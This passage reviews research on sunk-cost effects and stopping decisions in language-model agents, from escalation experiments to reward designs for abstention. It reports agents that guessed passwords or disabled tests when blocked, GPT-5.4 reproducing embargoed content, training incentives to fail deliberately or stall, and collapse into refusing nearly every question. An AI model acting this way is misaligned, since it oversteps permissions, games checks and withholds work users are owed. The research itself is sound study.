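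Researchers have since reported sunk cost effects in professional sport and venture capital. A 2018 study, cited on the reference page *sunk cost fallacy*, found that mice, rats and people were all sensitive to sunk costs once they had decided to pursue a reward. Records of real investments are hard to interpret, because people tend to spend more on options that looked better to begin with. Staw (1981) asked whether everyday examples of escalation are errors or only look like errors in hindsight.

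### Experiments with language models

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapted Staw's experiment for o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In the first of four studies, the model played a financial executive who either chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million or inherited a predecessor's choice. Five years later in the scenario, it divided another $20 million between the same divisions. The table gives the average amount the model gave to the division that had received the first investment, over 500 trials in each case.

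| Who made the first investment | After poor results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The model cut funding after poor results, and it cut slightly more when it had made the first choice itself. People show the opposite pattern, but the prompt told the model to base its decision on future earnings.

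In the second study, the model advised an executive who had a plan for the new money. After poor results, it never supported putting more into the same division. Barkett and colleagues take this as sound cost-benefit reasoning, but other results from the same study don't fit that interpretation. An adviser who followed the divisions' prospects would support moving money away from a failing division more often than away from a successful one. The model supported moving it away from a failing division only 12.6% of the time, compared with 85.8% for a successful one.

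The third study had two copies of the model exchange three rounds of messages before allocating the money. Equal partners escalated in 249 of 251 trials (99.2%), compared with 115 of 249 (46.2%) when one copy was in charge and the other only advised. In every trial, results were poor and the decision maker was responsible for the first investment. Without a comparison group, it is unclear whether past investment caused the escalation or the partners tended to agree on one division.

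The reported allocations also contain an error. The average shares given for the two groups, 0.462 and 0.992, are the same as the escalation rates and can't combine to give the reported overall average of 0.487. The counts fit the published significance test, so the error is probably in the shares.

In the last study, the model played an executive who had championed a declining division for over twenty years. It gave that division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget over 2,000 trials. But the prompt also gave the executive stock options that depended on the division, a divorce, a child's tuition fees and an insecure job, and described him as a leader confronting sunk costs. Those options give him a financial reason to support the division, whatever the company has already spent on it. Barkett and colleagues compared the result with an even split, but a suitable control would have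 used the same story with the options tied to the other division, or without the long history of support.

Another worry is that models have read about the classic experiments. Bose (2026) addresses this in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* by testing OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B with textbook and invented scenarios. Some prompts named the experiment and others didn't, and the model had an agreeable personality, a disagreeable one or none. Each of the twelve conditions had 160 responses.

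The sunk cost effect here is the difference in how often the model continued with and without a sentence about past investment. It was zero in nine conditions and at most 1.9 percentage points in the others, compared with about 35 points in Bose's benchmark for people. Naming the experiment made no difference, although in another test it raised the same model's conformity to a wrong majority from 0% to 83.3%.

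The choice in the prompts may have been too easy for a bias to show. The prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. A model that quits almost every time under those conditions might still give weight to past spending when the decision is close.

Broader benchmarks also suggest a small effect. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on management decisions and scored each bias from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. GPT-4o scored 0.12 for escalation of commitment, compared with 0.60 for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number mentioned earlier. Bose also cites a 2026 study of eight models that found weak to negligible sunk cost effects.

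In all of these experiments, the model answered questions about an imagined situation. None shows what an agent does after spending its own budget on a failing approach.

### Isolating the error in a working agent

An agent that repeats a failing approach may have misjudged its chances or may be copying its earlier actions, so persistence alone doesn't show a sunk cost effect. To isolate the effect, an experimenter could save a run partway through and make two copies with the same files, history and remaining budget. The experimenter would tell one copy that the work so far had cost 5 and the other that it had cost 500, and would explain to both that the difference came from a random price that no longer applies. Without this explanation, the agent might infer from the higher cost that the task was harder. If the agent continued more often when told the higher cost, past spending would be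 the cause.

The saved runs should be ones where continuing and quitting are about equally good. If one option is clearly better, the agent may choose it in both copies, as may have happened in Bose's experiment. Reliably detecting an effect of 10 percentage points would take about 390 runs per group.

No one appears to have run this exact test on a working agent. The closest experiment is in Xiao and Yu's *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026). Their agents searched small collections of invented documents to answer questions such as which organization the curator of a fictional event had founded. Before an agent began, Xiao and Yu placed ten searches in its history, which either followed a trail that didn't lead to the answer or retrieved unrelated documents. The two histories were similar in length, and the agent could make 12 more tool calls in either case.

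Xiao and Yu then counted the agent as switching to the productive trail if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from that trail. The dead-end history reduced switching in eight of nine models, all except MiniMax M2.5. Switching fell by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points in seven of the eight and by 63.5 points in Qwen3-Next, from 87% after the neutral history to 23.5% after the dead end.

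This is good evidence that a misleading history can keep an agent on the wrong path, but both histories contained the same amount of work, so sunk costs can't explain the difference. The dead-end searches may have made the wrong path look promising. The agent was also told to continue from where it had left off, which could mean continuing the dead-end search.

Xiao and Yu also described the same earlier work as either the agent's own or a previous assistant's, much as Staw had varied responsibility. They detected no difference in switching for any model. In a more exploratory version, the agents did the early searches themselves, with a search tool that steered them towards the dead end. Many finished before the tool began returning ordinary results, but those still working by then generally switched. The invented histories may therefore overstate how strongly agents stick to work they have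 actually done.

A small change to this experiment would test for a sunk-cost effect. Xiao and Yu could give every agent the same dead-end history and vary only the stated price of its ten searches.

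## How language-model agents stop in experiments

An agent can fail to stop for three reasons. It may misjudge the evidence, for example by mistaking a useless search result for progress. It may judge the evidence correctly but believe that continuing is worthwhile, perhaps because it overestimates its chance of success. Or it may judge both the evidence and the value of continuing correctly but take another step anyway.

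The agent in the first section's worked example should quit after its fifth failure. It would take a sixth step if it had overlooked two of the failures, if it had started with a belief of 0.8, or if it held the correct belief of 0.247 and ignored it. These cases need different remedies, but an observer who saw only the sixth step couldn't tell them apart.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the third fault as the value of the best action minus the value of the action the agent took, both calculated from the agent's own beliefs. If an agent believes that continuing is worth −2 and quitting is worth 0, continuing has a gap of 2, even if the belief is wrong.

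They measured this gap while the model gpt-oss-20b moved around a small grid with a key and a locked door, which is not a stopping task. Letting the model reason before each move reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.27. But they had to infer the model's values from its moves, and these values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it. Guessing among the four directions would predict 25%. Part of the gap may therefore be measurement error. In three more direct examples, the model correctly wrote that a wall blocked its chosen direction, then moved that way anyway.

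### A search tool that fails on purpose

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, measured all three parts of a stopping decision separately. Their agents answered questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with its own ten paragraphs, two of which contained the necessary facts. An agent had eight actions, including its final answer.

When the search tool failed, it returned a paragraph from another question's collection. It failed throughout some runs, while in others it recovered after one, two or three failures, started failing at the third result, or never failed. An agent would therefore do badly if it always left at the first bad result or if it never left.

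After each result, Zhang and colleagues copied the conversation and asked in the copy whether the result was useful. The question never appeared in the original conversation, so it couldn't influence the agent's next action. Wherever the researchers recorded these judgments, the agents judged 97% to 100% of a failing tool's results useless.

Most agents could recognize useful results. Four of the five models tested on this point judged a relevant paragraph useful 77% to 98% of the time when they first retrieved it, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 57% of the time. But Search-R1, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to search, called 89% of results useless even when the tool worked, so we can learn little from its judgments.

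The agents rarely acted on these judgments. After five "useless" judgments in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292, and the larger Qwen3-32B answered 19 of 284. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1 of 284 by itself, but when forced to answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right, using what it remembered from training.

### Whether the agents expected continuing to pay

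The basic instructions did not state that agents could take at most eight actions or that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so the agents might have had good reason to keep searching. To test this, Zhang and colleagues prompted the model, in further copies of the conversation, to estimate the probability of success if the agent continued and if it answered now.

Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own reports favored answering, and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443. If these reports reflect what the models believed, mistaken beliefs can't fully explain why either model so often failed to answer. Qwen3-8B, however, overestimated the value of continuing with a failing tool, so mistaken beliefs may be part of its problem.

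These three models would have succeeded more often if they had stopped earlier. After five useless judgments, answering at once succeeded 15% to 17% of the time, while continuing as the agents did succeeded at most 7% of the time. Much of that difference probably comes from never answering, rather than from searching too long. An agent that kept searching but used its last action to answer from memory would have kept most of its chance of being right.

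### Comparing histories at the same step

An agent that answers after many failures may be responding to the failures or only to the number of steps it has taken. If a tool fails from the start, failures and steps increase together. Zhang and colleagues separate their effects by comparing decisions at the same step between runs where the agent has judged every result useless and runs where it judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful.

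The *same-step contrast* is the probability of answering in the first group minus the probability in the second group. It is zero for an agent that stops at a fixed step or a deadline, and positive for one that stops because useless results have accumulated. In simulations, the contrast was zero for an agent that always answered at its sixth action, but a simpler measure made the agent falsely appear to be responding to failures.

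A negative contrast is harder to interpret because an agent that has found something useful may sensibly answer sooner, so Zhang and colleagues also estimated the effect of each additional useless judgment while controlling for earlier useful ones. With the basic instructions, each additional useless judgment lowered the three smallest models' estimated probability of answering by only 1 to 2 percentage points.

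### Permission, budgets, rules and prices

Zhang and colleagues then changed the instructions to tell agents that they could answer from memory, and in some versions added a limit of eight actions with a counter. They also tried a written rule to answer after five useless results in a row, and a penalty of 0.05 per search or lookup when a right answer was worth 1. In the last two rows of the table, the surrounding program enforced the rule by removing every action except answering. Each cell gives the average success rate over the six patterns of failure, with the same-step contrast in brackets.

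| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 19% (−0.11) | 26% (−0.02) | 45% (−0.06) | 51% (−0.07) |
| Permission to use memory | 21% (−0.16) | 27% (−0.19) | 42% (−0.32) | 52% (+0.01) |
| Permission and stated budget | 33% (−0.18) | 31% (−0.10) | 46% (−0.20) | 58% (0.00) |
| Permission and stated rule | 21% (−0.31) | 27% (+0.09) | 44% (−0.18) | 53% (+0.08) |
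| Permission, budget and price | 33% (−0.18) | 32% (−0.17) | 46% (−0.19) | 58% (+0.09) |
| Enforced rule | 24% (+0.33) | 33% (+0.37) | 47% (+0.33) | 57% (+0.33) |
| Budget and enforced rule | 38% (+0.21) | 34% (+0.27) | 48% (+0.20) | 58% (+0.19) |

Qwen3-8B stopped too readily when it was allowed to stop. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result on 55% of questions. The stated rule worked partly as intended for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, but the other two models answered early regardless of what they had judged.

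For three models, stating the budget worked as well as enforcing the rule, and for Qwen2.5-7B it worked better. The three smaller models mostly waited for the deadline, and when a tool was failing they gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the last action. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget, the typical answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The number of searches roughly doubled, but the success rate did not improve.

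Agents can reasonably wait for the deadline when searches are free, so putting a price on searches is a fairer test of whether they stop based on the evidence. Even when told the price, the three smaller models mostly answered at the deadline, and each additional search they judged useless made them about 5 percentage points less likely to answer. This is good evidence that they failed to act properly on their judgments, although they didn't know how often a failed tool would recover.

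Having a working alternative to the failing tool helped some models. Zhang and colleagues added a backup search tool that always worked but that the instructions described as slower and more expensive. When the main tool failed throughout, 95% of Qwen3-32B's runs had switched to the backup by the fourth action, but only 17% of Llama-3.1-8B's had. Llama's success rate was 5%, compared with 50% when the main tool worked.

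The three smaller models were also given a running count of their useless judgments and asked to weigh answering against continuing. The same-step contrast stayed negative, so losing count doesn't explain the failure either.

### What the enforced rule achieved

Enforcing the rule raised the success rate by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four models in the table and Claude Haiku 4.5. The positive contrasts in the table result from the rule, so they aren't evidence that the models had learned to stop. When a tool was failing, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B still typically answered at the sixth action after the budget doubled.

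Part of the gain came simply from making agents answer. Zhang and colleagues replaced the agent's judgments with random ones that came out "useless" equally often. For Qwen2.5-7B, the random judgments produced 3.4 of the 4.5 points gained by the real rule. For Qwen3-8B, they produced only 0.5 of 2.6 points, so accurate judgments mattered more for that model. A simple program that counted words shared with the question did about as well as the agents' own judgments.

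The rule is a crude version of the sequential tests described earlier, with a threshold fitted to tools that recover after at most three failures. When the tool recovered after five failures, the rule made Qwen3-8B give up just before the tool started working, and its success rate fell from 41% to 20%.

Asking the agent for a judgment after every result also takes computation. If each request counted as a search, the enforced rule would do worse than the stated budget. A program that used keywords to find the judgment in the agent's reasoning avoided most of this computation. For three models, the success rate with this program stayed within about one percentage point of the original rule's, but Qwen2.5-7B rarely wrote its judgments down.

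### Stronger models and exceptions

With the basic instructions, only Claude Sonnet 5 based its stopping partly on the evidence. It gave an answer on 69 of 100 questions when the tool failed throughout. Zhang and colleagues had not saved most of its judgments, so they compared its behavior when the tool failed from the start with its behavior when the tool failed from the third result. At the same step, Sonnet was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the tool had failed from the start.

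Sonnet still used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the rule would have stopped it. Enforcing the rule raised its success rate with a permanently failing tool from 40% to 51%. The average gain over all six patterns was 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant with 100 questions.

Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 66% of 200 questions when the price and budget were stated, compared with 61% under the enforced rule and 52% with the basic instructions. The comparison slightly favors the stated price because those runs also handled formatting errors better. Haiku answered nearly every question, but how long the tool failed made almost no difference to when it answered, so a high success rate doesn't show that an agent is using the evidence.

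More reasoning did not reliably help. When the tool failed throughout, turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised the share of questions it answered from 11% to 97%. But when the tool would have recovered after two failures, the model with reasoning mode on answered 47% of questions before seeing a real result.

The main pattern held on 300 new questions and on a separate fact-checking task. It also held when the useless paragraphs were on the right topic, although agents recognized them less often. All these failures were artificial, so the results may not carry over to tools that return partial or outdated information.

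### Agents that have already seen the obstacle

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, studied coding agents that met obstacles they couldn't remove. They altered the environment in 102 repair tasks, for example by making the source code read-only. For each obstacle, they specified in advance what an agent had to observe before it had enough evidence to stop. With read-only code, the agent had to have an edit refused and also either inspect the file's ownership or fail to change its permissions.

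When a task needed outside help, 98.6% of runs collected enough evidence to show that it did, typically within the first ten of 80 steps. A third of the runs still used all 80 steps. Some agents guessed passwords or disabled tests after collecting this evidence.

Adding a tool for handing the task to a person reduced the share of runs that exhausted the budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. The instructions also told agents that not completing the task was acceptable, so the change affected both the available actions and the apparent payoff of stopping. The large effect suggests that most of these agents could recognize the obstacle, but it doesn't show whether they had undervalued stopping or failed to act on what they believed.

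Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool. Chen and colleagues gave this model a monitor that detected the pattern of evidence and prompted a review of the remaining work. After the environment was repaired, its success rate on a separate set of tasks was 21.8% with the monitor and 7.6% without it. But stopping in time doesn't guarantee a useful handover. About 36% of the agents' reports only partly described what they had done and tested.

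In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents refrain from acting only when they should. They built 263 pairs of tasks that differed in one detail, such as a missing fact or a broken tool. The agent should complete one task in each pair and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right. On average, models acted correctly on 81% of the tasks they should complete but held back on only 59% of the tasks they shouldn't. Models that did better on ordinary tasks weren't better at holding back. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved at holding back, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models improved at acting but got worse at holding back.

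In some tasks, the obstacle became visible only during the run. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already received the warning in a tool's output. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether these agents understood the warning or expected acting to be worthwhile. A few examples point more clearly to a poor choice of action. GPT-5.4 read out a label saying that a document was confidential and embargoed, then reproduced the protected content.

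### Inviting older models to leave

Two 2025 studies tested whether agents stop when given the option. The models they tested are now old, so the numbers are a poor guide to current agents, but the comparisons are still informative.

Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models in simulated environments. One method changed the agent's instructions to include an invitation to exit. The other asked the same model a separate yes-or-no question after every step and ended the run if the model answered yes. The table shows the success rate and average number of steps on household tasks in ALFWorld.

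| Model | No exit | Invitation to exit | Separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23%, 33 steps | 14%, 16 steps | 21%, 10 steps |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76%, 19 steps | 61%, 14 steps | 70%, 13 steps |
| Mistral 7B | 21%, 35 steps | 15%, 24 steps | 11%, 25 steps |
| Mistral 24B | 58%, 26 steps | 31%, 17 steps | 58%, 21 steps |

The loss of success depended heavily on the model and method, though Lu and colleagues describe it as minor. The separate check cut Llama 3.1 8B's success from 41% to 16% in BabyAI, a navigation game. For Mistral 24B, the check lowered the average number of steps per solved task from about 45 to about 36, while the invitation raised it to about 56. These step counts exclude the computation used for the checks.

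The same model could thus decide quite differently when choosing an action than when asked only whether to stop. This is consistent with a gap between judgment and action, but the study didn't record the agents' judgments or beliefs separately, so its results can't show what went wrong.

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested quitting as a safety measure in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*. Twelve models worked through 144 simulated tasks with ambiguous instructions and potentially harmful actions, such as making payments or unlocking doors. Another language model scored their safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

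Telling agents that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17. Telling them that they must quit in certain cases, such as when they couldn't rule out harm, raised it by 0.39 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of tasks under the stricter instructions, and its safety score rose from 1.02 to 2.23. Llama 3.1 8B quit fewer than 1% of tasks and became no safer.

Helpfulness fell slightly on average, but the effect varied by model. Among the six proprietary models, it fell by about 0.10, and GPT-4o's fell by 0.31. Among the open models, most of which seldom quit, it rose slightly on average. The tasks were chosen to be risky, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same instructions would make an agent abandon safe work.

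The stricter instructions changed when an agent should quit, so their success doesn't show which fault had kept agents going before. They also required a simpler judgment than Zhang and colleagues' stated rule. An agent can often recognize an ambiguous payment request from the request itself, but it has to combine several results before abandoning a failing search tool. This may explain why written instructions worked better for some models in the safety experiment, though the two studies also used different models and tasks.

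## How training rewards make agents persist or quit

Many agents in the previous section kept searching after they had judged their results useless, and their training may be part of the reason. Developers often train language models with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for everything else, and under that reward an agent gains nothing by stopping.

### The threshold that a reward implies

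Let R be the reward for a right answer, W the reward for a wrong one and A the reward for abstaining. An agent with probability p of being right expects pR + (1 − p)W if it answers. It should abstain when A is larger than this, which means when

$$p < \frac{A-W}{R-W}$$

| Right | Abstain | Wrong | Abstain when the chance of success is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
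| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −4.5 | 0.82 |

In the first row the threshold is 0, so quitting never beats trying, even if the agent has a 1% chance of success. If its user could get help worth 0.6, the agent should hand over any task on which its chance of success is below 60%, but its training rewards it for trying. A developer can correct for this in training or, as Davidov and colleagues do, apply a fallback value when the model is used.

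### Step penalties and discounting

A penalty for each step gives the agent a reason to quit, but it can also make long tasks not worth starting. At 0.02 a step, the penalties for a 50-step task add up to 1. If the agent has a 60% chance of earning a reward of 1, the task's expected value is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the agent should not start. If success were certain, the expected value would be 0. At a 60% chance of success, completing all 50 steps is worthwhile only if the penalty is below 0.012 a step.

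Discounting lowers the value of a late reward but can't make it negative. With a discount factor of 0.98, a reward of 1 after 50 steps is worth 0.36 at the start, and a 60% chance of it is worth 0.22. The agent should start if quitting earns 0, but not if abstaining at once earns 0.3. Discounting also shrinks late penalties, so an agent that is bound to fail and can't abstain has a reason to stall. With the same discount factor, a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer counts as only 0.36 if the agent delays the answer by 50 steps.

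### What a time limit hides

Training runs usually end after a fixed number of steps. If steps carry no penalty, an agent earns 0 on a hopeless task whether it quits at step 5 or works until the limit at step 100. The extra 95 steps use computation but don't change the reward.

A step penalty doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the agent loses 0.02 per step and 1 for giving up, with a discount factor of 0.99. An agent that worked forever on a hopeless task would lose 2 in total, so it should give up. But if training stops the run after 25 steps and treats this as the real end of the task, the agent loses only 0.44 by persisting. It learns to persist, which is the wrong choice once the limit is removed.

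*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends *bootstrapping* at the cutoff if a task has a time limit only during training. This means the learner adds its own estimate of the reward that would have followed. If the limit is part of the task, the paper recommends showing the agent how much time remains, because its chance of success depends on that. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also recommends bootstrapping at time limits for simulated walking robots, and notes that researchers often don't document this choice.

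### Groups in which every run earns the same reward

Many developers train language models with GRPO, a method that compares several runs at the same task. If run i earns a reward rᵢ, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are over the group. Training makes the actions in runs with positive advantages more likely and those in runs with negative advantages less likely.

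If every run in the group earns the same reward, the method sets all the advantages to zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) points out that with rewards of 0 and 1, this happens exactly when all the runs are right or all are wrong. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the rewards then have no effect on the update. Only the KL penalty, if the developer uses one, still affects it, by discouraging the model from moving away from its original behaviour. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) confirmed this on 190 mathematics problems that a model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts.

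On an impossible task, a run that quits after three steps and one that uses the whole budget both get a reward of 0, so the agent learns nothing about quitting. Rewarding abstention would give the two runs different rewards, but only if at least one run abstains. If an agent abstains once in 1,000 runs, only 0.8% of groups of eight runs will include an abstention. If every run in a group abstains, the rewards are again equal and the agent learns nothing from them, so it can get stuck either almost never abstaining or always abstaining.

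Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the effect of a penalty's size. If every run in a group fails and the rewards differ only because some runs took more steps, a penalty of 0.0001 per step produces the same advantages as one of 0.02. Even a tiny penalty can therefore push an agent strongly towards quitting early on tasks it rarely solves.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several existing remedies for groups of runs that all receive the same reward. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples others, while GRESO tries to predict and skip them. Both methods avoid wasted updates, but neither can teach an agent to abstain on a task where none of its runs abstain.

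### How abstention training collapses

A reward that sets the right threshold for answering can still produce the wrong policy. In *Abstention as an Action*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study models that earn 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Under this reward, a model should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). They prove that, under certain conditions, training drives such a model towards abstaining on everything.

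Suppose λ is 4.5, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 82%. Half of the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. Answering an easy question is worth 0.45 on average, and answering a hard one is worth −3.4. The best policy answers only the easy ones and averages 0.225 per question. But a model that starts by answering everything averages −1.475, and the large losses on hard questions train it to answer less often. If the same adjustment applies to both kinds of question, it stops answering the easy ones too.

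The KL penalty should pull the model back, but it fades at the same time. Let s be the probability of answering, v the internal score that determines it, v₀ the score before training, β the strength of the KL penalty and m the average reward for answering. The total push on v is

$$s(1-s)\,[\,m-\beta(v-v_0)\,]$$

The factor s(1 − s) multiplies the gradients from both the reward and the KL penalty. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. This drop makes both gradients about 250 times smaller, so training barely changes how often the model answers. The gradient from an entropy bonus, which rewards varied behaviour, shrinks in the same way.

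The collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question loses reward on average.
- Questions share an internal signal of limited range, so that discouraging one answer discourages others.
- Abstaining is a separate action that the model chooses during training.

Removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse in the models that the theorem covers. In the example above, setting λ = 1 makes the first condition fail, because answering everything then earns 0.1 on average. When the conditions hold, along with some technical ones, the average reward is roughly proportional to −1/t, where t is training time, so it rises towards zero. A developer watching the reward would see steady improvement while the model answered fewer and fewer questions.

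GRPO can make a model answer too often, although the theorem doesn't predict that the model will stop abstaining entirely. Suppose one run in a group of eight answers and the other seven abstain. The answering run's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty λ. A penalty of 4.5 therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the chance of success above which training encourages answering falls from 82% to 50%. On a question with a 70% chance of success, training encourages answering even though it loses 0.65 on average. This effect lasts only while answers are rare, so the model ends up answering such questions in roughly one run per group.

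Che and colleagues tested the collapse on short factual questions, using a training method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The model's first token determined whether it answered or refused. On 500 questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. The collapse did not occur when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, which is good evidence that losses on those questions caused it.

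A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, then recovered after more than 6,000 steps. So the collapse can be temporary, but few developers would train for that long. Both models came from the same family, and Che and colleagues chose a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose reward. They did not test free-text refusals or multi-step tasks.

### Training a confidence report

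Che and colleagues' repair is to make the model answer every question in training and also report a confidence c. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$\alpha Y + 1-(Y-c)^2$$

The developer applies the threshold only when the model is in use. Because the model can't abstain during training, it can't get stuck abstaining.

The weight α must be greater than 1. Without the first term, a model that has a 30% chance of success and reports 30% earns 0.79 on average, but it could earn 1 by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting 0%. With α = 2, the honest attempt earns 1.39 on average while the wrong answer still earns 1, so the model has no reason to fail deliberately.

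In three training runs of the smaller model, the share of questions above the confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The confidence scores came from a simple readout of the model's internal state, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would learn to state its confidence accurately in words.

An agent trained by the same method would finish every training run and report its confidence along the way. This would use more computation but avoid the censoring described earlier. The method would be unsuitable where finishing a bad run could do real damage.

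### Abstention rewards that depend on difficulty

Other researchers keep abstention as an action but vary its reward by question. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) start with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. They estimate the chance of success p̂ from the group's runs that gave an answer, then add 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of the runs that abstained.

The adjustment encourages abstaining on hard questions and discourages it on easy ones. Because it changes sign at 50%, where the threshold already was, it strengthens the existing preference without moving the threshold. It does nothing if no run abstains, because there is no advantage to adjust, or if every run abstains, because there is no p̂.

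Pan and colleagues tested this on single answers, with one training run per setting. The adjustment gave a better balance of correct and unnecessary abstentions on 17 of 31 sets of questions. If it made no difference, a result at least that good would occur about 36% of the time. Reducing the adjustment to 0.3 times its size made both abstention and accuracy much worse, which suggests that training was unstable. In the abstract, Pan and colleagues claim the best scores in five of six categories, but in the results section they report the top score in only one category for Llama and two for Qwen.

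Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained agents that search Wikipedia over several turns. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Their method, AWA-RL, first estimates the chance p that an agent trained without abstention would answer each question correctly. The basic reward for abstaining is then

$$1-p^{\gamma}$$

where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. A lower γ makes abstaining less attractive. If the agent's chance equals the estimate, it should abstain below 50% when γ is 1 and below about 25% when γ is 0.2. The method also lowers the reward when the agent abstains more often than expected and raises it when the agent abstains too rarely.

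Their tests of a fixed reward show why such adjustments are needed. When they trained an agent from scratch with a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, it learned to refuse 99.9% of questions. Without that reward, the same kind of agent learned to answer 49% correctly, so answering could have earned about ten times as much reward as refusing. Refusing probably earned more early on, before the agent had learned to search.

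Zhang and colleagues also trained agents that had already learned from a stronger model's examples how to search. When the training questions included unanswerable ones, these agents had the opposite problem and almost never refused, perhaps because they tried refusing in too few runs for training to reinforce it.

| Training after learning to search | Right | Refused | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
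| No reward for abstaining | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| 30% unanswerable questions | 55.7% | 1.8% | 56.7% |
| Fixed reward of 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Fixed reward of 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 73.8% |

The best agent depends on the fallback value. If wrong answers are worth 0, AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 is the best in the table when a refusal is worth between about 0.16 and 0.37 of a right answer. Training with unanswerable questions is better when a refusal is worth less than that, and a higher γ is better when it is worth more. The tests used one 7-billion-parameter model.

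Making the reward depend on difficulty also distorts the decision during a run. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns about 0.02 on a question with an estimated 90% chance of success and 0.45 on one with a 5% chance. Suppose the searches go badly on the first question and well on the second, leaving the agent with a 10% chance on both. Under the basic reward, the agent does best by answering the first and abstaining on the second. If handing over is worth 0.2 to the user, the agent should abstain on both, because only its current chance of success matters.

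### Pairs of cases that differ in one step

In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) used labelled examples to teach a model when to stop. Their main test was a simulated medical interview in which the model decides after each answer whether to ask another question or let a second model make the diagnosis. They looked for moments when one answer raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points, and labelled these "stop". They then replaced the last question with a less useful one, so that the chance fell below 30%, and labelled the new version "continue".

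The two versions are almost the same length, so the model can't learn to stop just because a conversation is long. Ordinary fine-tuning appeared to teach this shortcut. On unfamiliar skin conditions, it did worse than stopping after a fixed number of questions, while CaRT did better. CaRT also improved accuracy on competition mathematics while using less text, although each problem required only a single answer.

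Liu and colleagues also added written explanations to the training examples. On 102 paired conversations, the untrained model made the right choice 57% of the time. Training on pairs raised this to 85% without explanations but only to 66% with them. A simple classifier reading the models' internal states did better when the training examples included explanations, but its test set was small and the confidence intervals overlapped.

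CaRT teaches an agent when it knows enough to answer, not when to give up. Every "continue" example rests on the assumption that more questions could help, and the medical evaluation left out conversations in which the chance of a correct diagnosis never reached 10%. Pairs for teaching an agent to quit would need to contrast a run that can still recover with a similar one that can't.

### Practising on impossible tasks

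In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents to use tools that sometimes fail. In some runs the agent can recover by retrying, in others it has to switch to another tool, and in the rest every route is blocked and it should hand the task to a person. Training begins with runs where retrying works and adds blocked runs last, until they make up 25% of the total.

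The reward has no positive term for handing over a task. A completed task earns up to 1, minus 0.02 for each turn after the twelfth. An unfinished task earns at most 0.3, in proportion to the number of required actions the agent took. Without this partial credit, 38% of training tasks would have given no signal, because every run of the task would have earned the same reward.

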